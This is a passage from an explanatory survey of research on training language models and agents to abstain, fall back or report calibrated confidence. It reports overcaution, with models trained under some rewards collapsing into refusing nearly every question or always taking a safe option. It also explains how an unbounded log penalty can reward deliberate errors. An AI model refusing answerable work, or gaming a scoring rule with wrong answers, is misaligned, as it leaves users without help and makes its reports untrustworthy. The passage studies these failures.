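|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no refusal reward | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| From scratch, fixed reward of 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After examples, no refusal reward | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After examples, fixed reward of 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After examples, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

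Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had a less predictable effect. When they made up 30% of the data, the model trained from scratch refused 52% of test questions, while the one that had seen examples refused 2%.

Zhang and colleagues warn that users who ask about minority cultures or about topics in less common languages may get more refusals under their method, because models tend to know less about these subjects.

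### Keeping a reason to try

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead, rewarding success with 1, a fallback with c and an error with 0. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds c. In a maze where the agent could head for the goal or an easily reached safe square, an agent trained with a standard method learned to always choose the safe square for every tested c of 0.3 or more. At c = 0.1, it stopped using the safe square.

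Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log(chance of success) + c log(chance of no error).

As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls more steeply, which offsets the shrinking gradient. In practice, a rare success in a group of attempts gets a large weight. With c = 0.4, if one of 16 attempts succeeds and the rest are fallbacks, the success gets a weight of about 0.63 and each fallback about 0.03. A group with no successes still doesn't push the model towards answering, so the method works better with more attempts per question.

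The logarithms also change the best policy. If the model would be right with probability q whenever it tries, this objective is highest when the model always tries if q ≥ c and tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) if q < c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it should try 40% of the time, whereas the original reward favours never trying, so avoiding collapse means accepting some guessing.

Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with five values of c. Each value had its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction (c = 0.8) reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

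This is a large improvement, but the model was still less cautious than c = 0.8 requires. With 79.1% errors, at most 20.9% of the answers under the boldest instruction were right, so at most 17.8% were right under the most cautious one. No more than two-thirds of the answers it gave were therefore correct. When c is 0.8, λ is 4, and 17.8% right and 8.9% wrong gives an average score of −0.18, which is worse than always abstaining. These answers score better than abstaining only if λ is below 2.

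The caution carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions in history, medicine and geography, measures how well a model chooses when to abstain. The score rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

### Following a requested confidence

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty and argued that a single small model may lack the capacity to handle every level of risk. An earlier method that stated the required confidence in the prompt had also failed, because the model behaved the same way whatever confidence was stated. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that failure to GRPO's normalisation.

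In RLEC, the user requests a confidence p, and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p), which is −1 at p = 0.5 and −9 at p = 0.9. Most groups of attempts contain only one or two different rewards, and in these groups dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would remove the effect of p, so RLEC leaves out the division.

The largest penalties then dominate training and make it unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards by (1 − p)^b and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer at p = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9, so the break-even confidence is still 0.9. Abstention fluctuated sharply when b was fixed at 0, and the model didn't learn to distinguish the targets when b was fixed at 1.

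Averaged over eight benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters raised its abstention rate from about 19% to 49% as the requested accuracy, p, rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore abstain more when the stakes are higher, but its accuracy was still below the requested 90%.

Training used values of p up to 0.90, but on AIME the same trends continued up to 0.95. The model did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge on which it gets only 4.75% right when it has to answer. Averaged over ten targets, its accuracy fell 38 percentage points short of the target, compared with 39 for a model with no abstention training. When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, the average shortfall was only 1.3 points, because most of the questions come from the easier benchmarks.

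Moon's training experiment shows how fragile such control can be. It trained models on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, rather than by reinforcement learning. A model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second model, trained at four thresholds, correctly answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.75, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions the first model answered from 1% to over 93%, and it also removed the second model's caution.

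### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also have the model always answer and state its confidence, and apply the threshold afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend this because the model then has no abstain action to collapse into. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models this way with a method called RLCR. If q is now the stated confidence, the reward is

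1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

If an answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when the model reports a confidence of q = p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance of being right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward deliberate errors even though it is an honest scoring rule. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

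Comparisons between the two approaches give mixed results. Arora et al. found that GracefulRL gave more right answers than RLCR at the same error rate. He et al. used a score that counts both accuracy and willingness to answer. Pooled over all questions, RLCR scored higher with 4 billion parameters (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with 30 billion (0.261 against 0.236). The RLCR model's stated confidence came only in steps of 10 percentage points, so no threshold could separate 92% from 98%.

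Calibration doesn't always transfer to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained models on trivia with a reward based on the same squared error. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 15.7 percentage points on trivia and 33.3 on school arithmetic. The arithmetic gap was slightly worse than the untrained model's 32.2, although the trained model had become better at ranking its answers. Training towards targets based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, reduced the arithmetic gap to 3.2 points.

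Moving the threshold outside the model doesn't solve this problem. Moon calibrated models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a threshold of 0.75 to another. The models did worse than always abstaining, and when the two sets were swapped, they were too cautious.

### Confidence over many steps

An agent carrying out a long task needs to know whether the whole attempt will succeed. Lin and colleagues show that accurate confidence at each step is not enough to determine this. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all ten steps are right about 60% of the time. If the errors always occur in the same runs, all ten are right 95% of the time. The agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step in both cases.

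In real runs of up to 50 steps with four models, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were correlated. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained agents to state at each step their chance of completing the task, and scored each statement against the final outcome. The first live test used ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that the agent completed about 20% of the time. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it rarely succeeded, as its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16.

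After training, the agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, even at its first step. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But training did not measurably help it tell good and bad attempts at the same task apart. Such an agent can hand over a difficult task at the start but may not notice when its attempt at an easy one is going wrong.

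When Hathidara repeated the training in a second text environment, TextWorld, the agent did get better at distinguishing attempts during the first three steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. A live test on a simulated shopping site was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

### Stopping and recovering

Even an agent that knows it is about to fail may not know how to succeed. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, considers a gate that replaces an answer when confidence is low. Let e be the share of replaced answers that were wrong, r the chance that a replacement fixes a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

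(share of answers replaced) × [e × r − (1 − e) × h].

If the gate replaces 20% of answers and 70% of those were wrong (e = 0.7), accuracy rises by 3 percentage points when the replacements correct 30% of the wrong answers (r = 0.3) and make 20% of the right ones wrong (h = 0.2). If the replacements correct none of the wrong answers (r = 0), accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Better error detection could reduce that loss but couldn't turn it into a gain.

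In one of Sethi's tests, a confidence signal ranked right answers above wrong ones 99% of the time, but acting on it changed no outcomes and took more than four times as many calls to the model. A larger test also showed no clear benefit, but it had little chance of detecting one. On one set of problems, the original answers contained only four errors, and a statistically significant result required at least six changed outcomes.

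Replacing an abstention carries less risk than replacing an answer, which might have been right. Mohamadi and colleagues asked their λ = 1 model the same puzzle again whenever it abstained, and the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model could sometimes solve these puzzles. Asking again would help less with a fact it had never learned, and each new attempt is another chance to give a wrong answer.

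Training an agent to value a fallback can also improve the choices it makes before it needs the fallback. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. An agent rewarded only for clearing the board succeeded in 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%, with errors more common towards the end. An agent that also received a fallback reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing succeeded in 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that playing safely kept the agent in positions from which it was easier to win. The agents had trained on puzzles that took 8 turns and played these games over 12, so the caution carried over to somewhat longer games. They have not yet tested the method on coding agents or much longer tasks.
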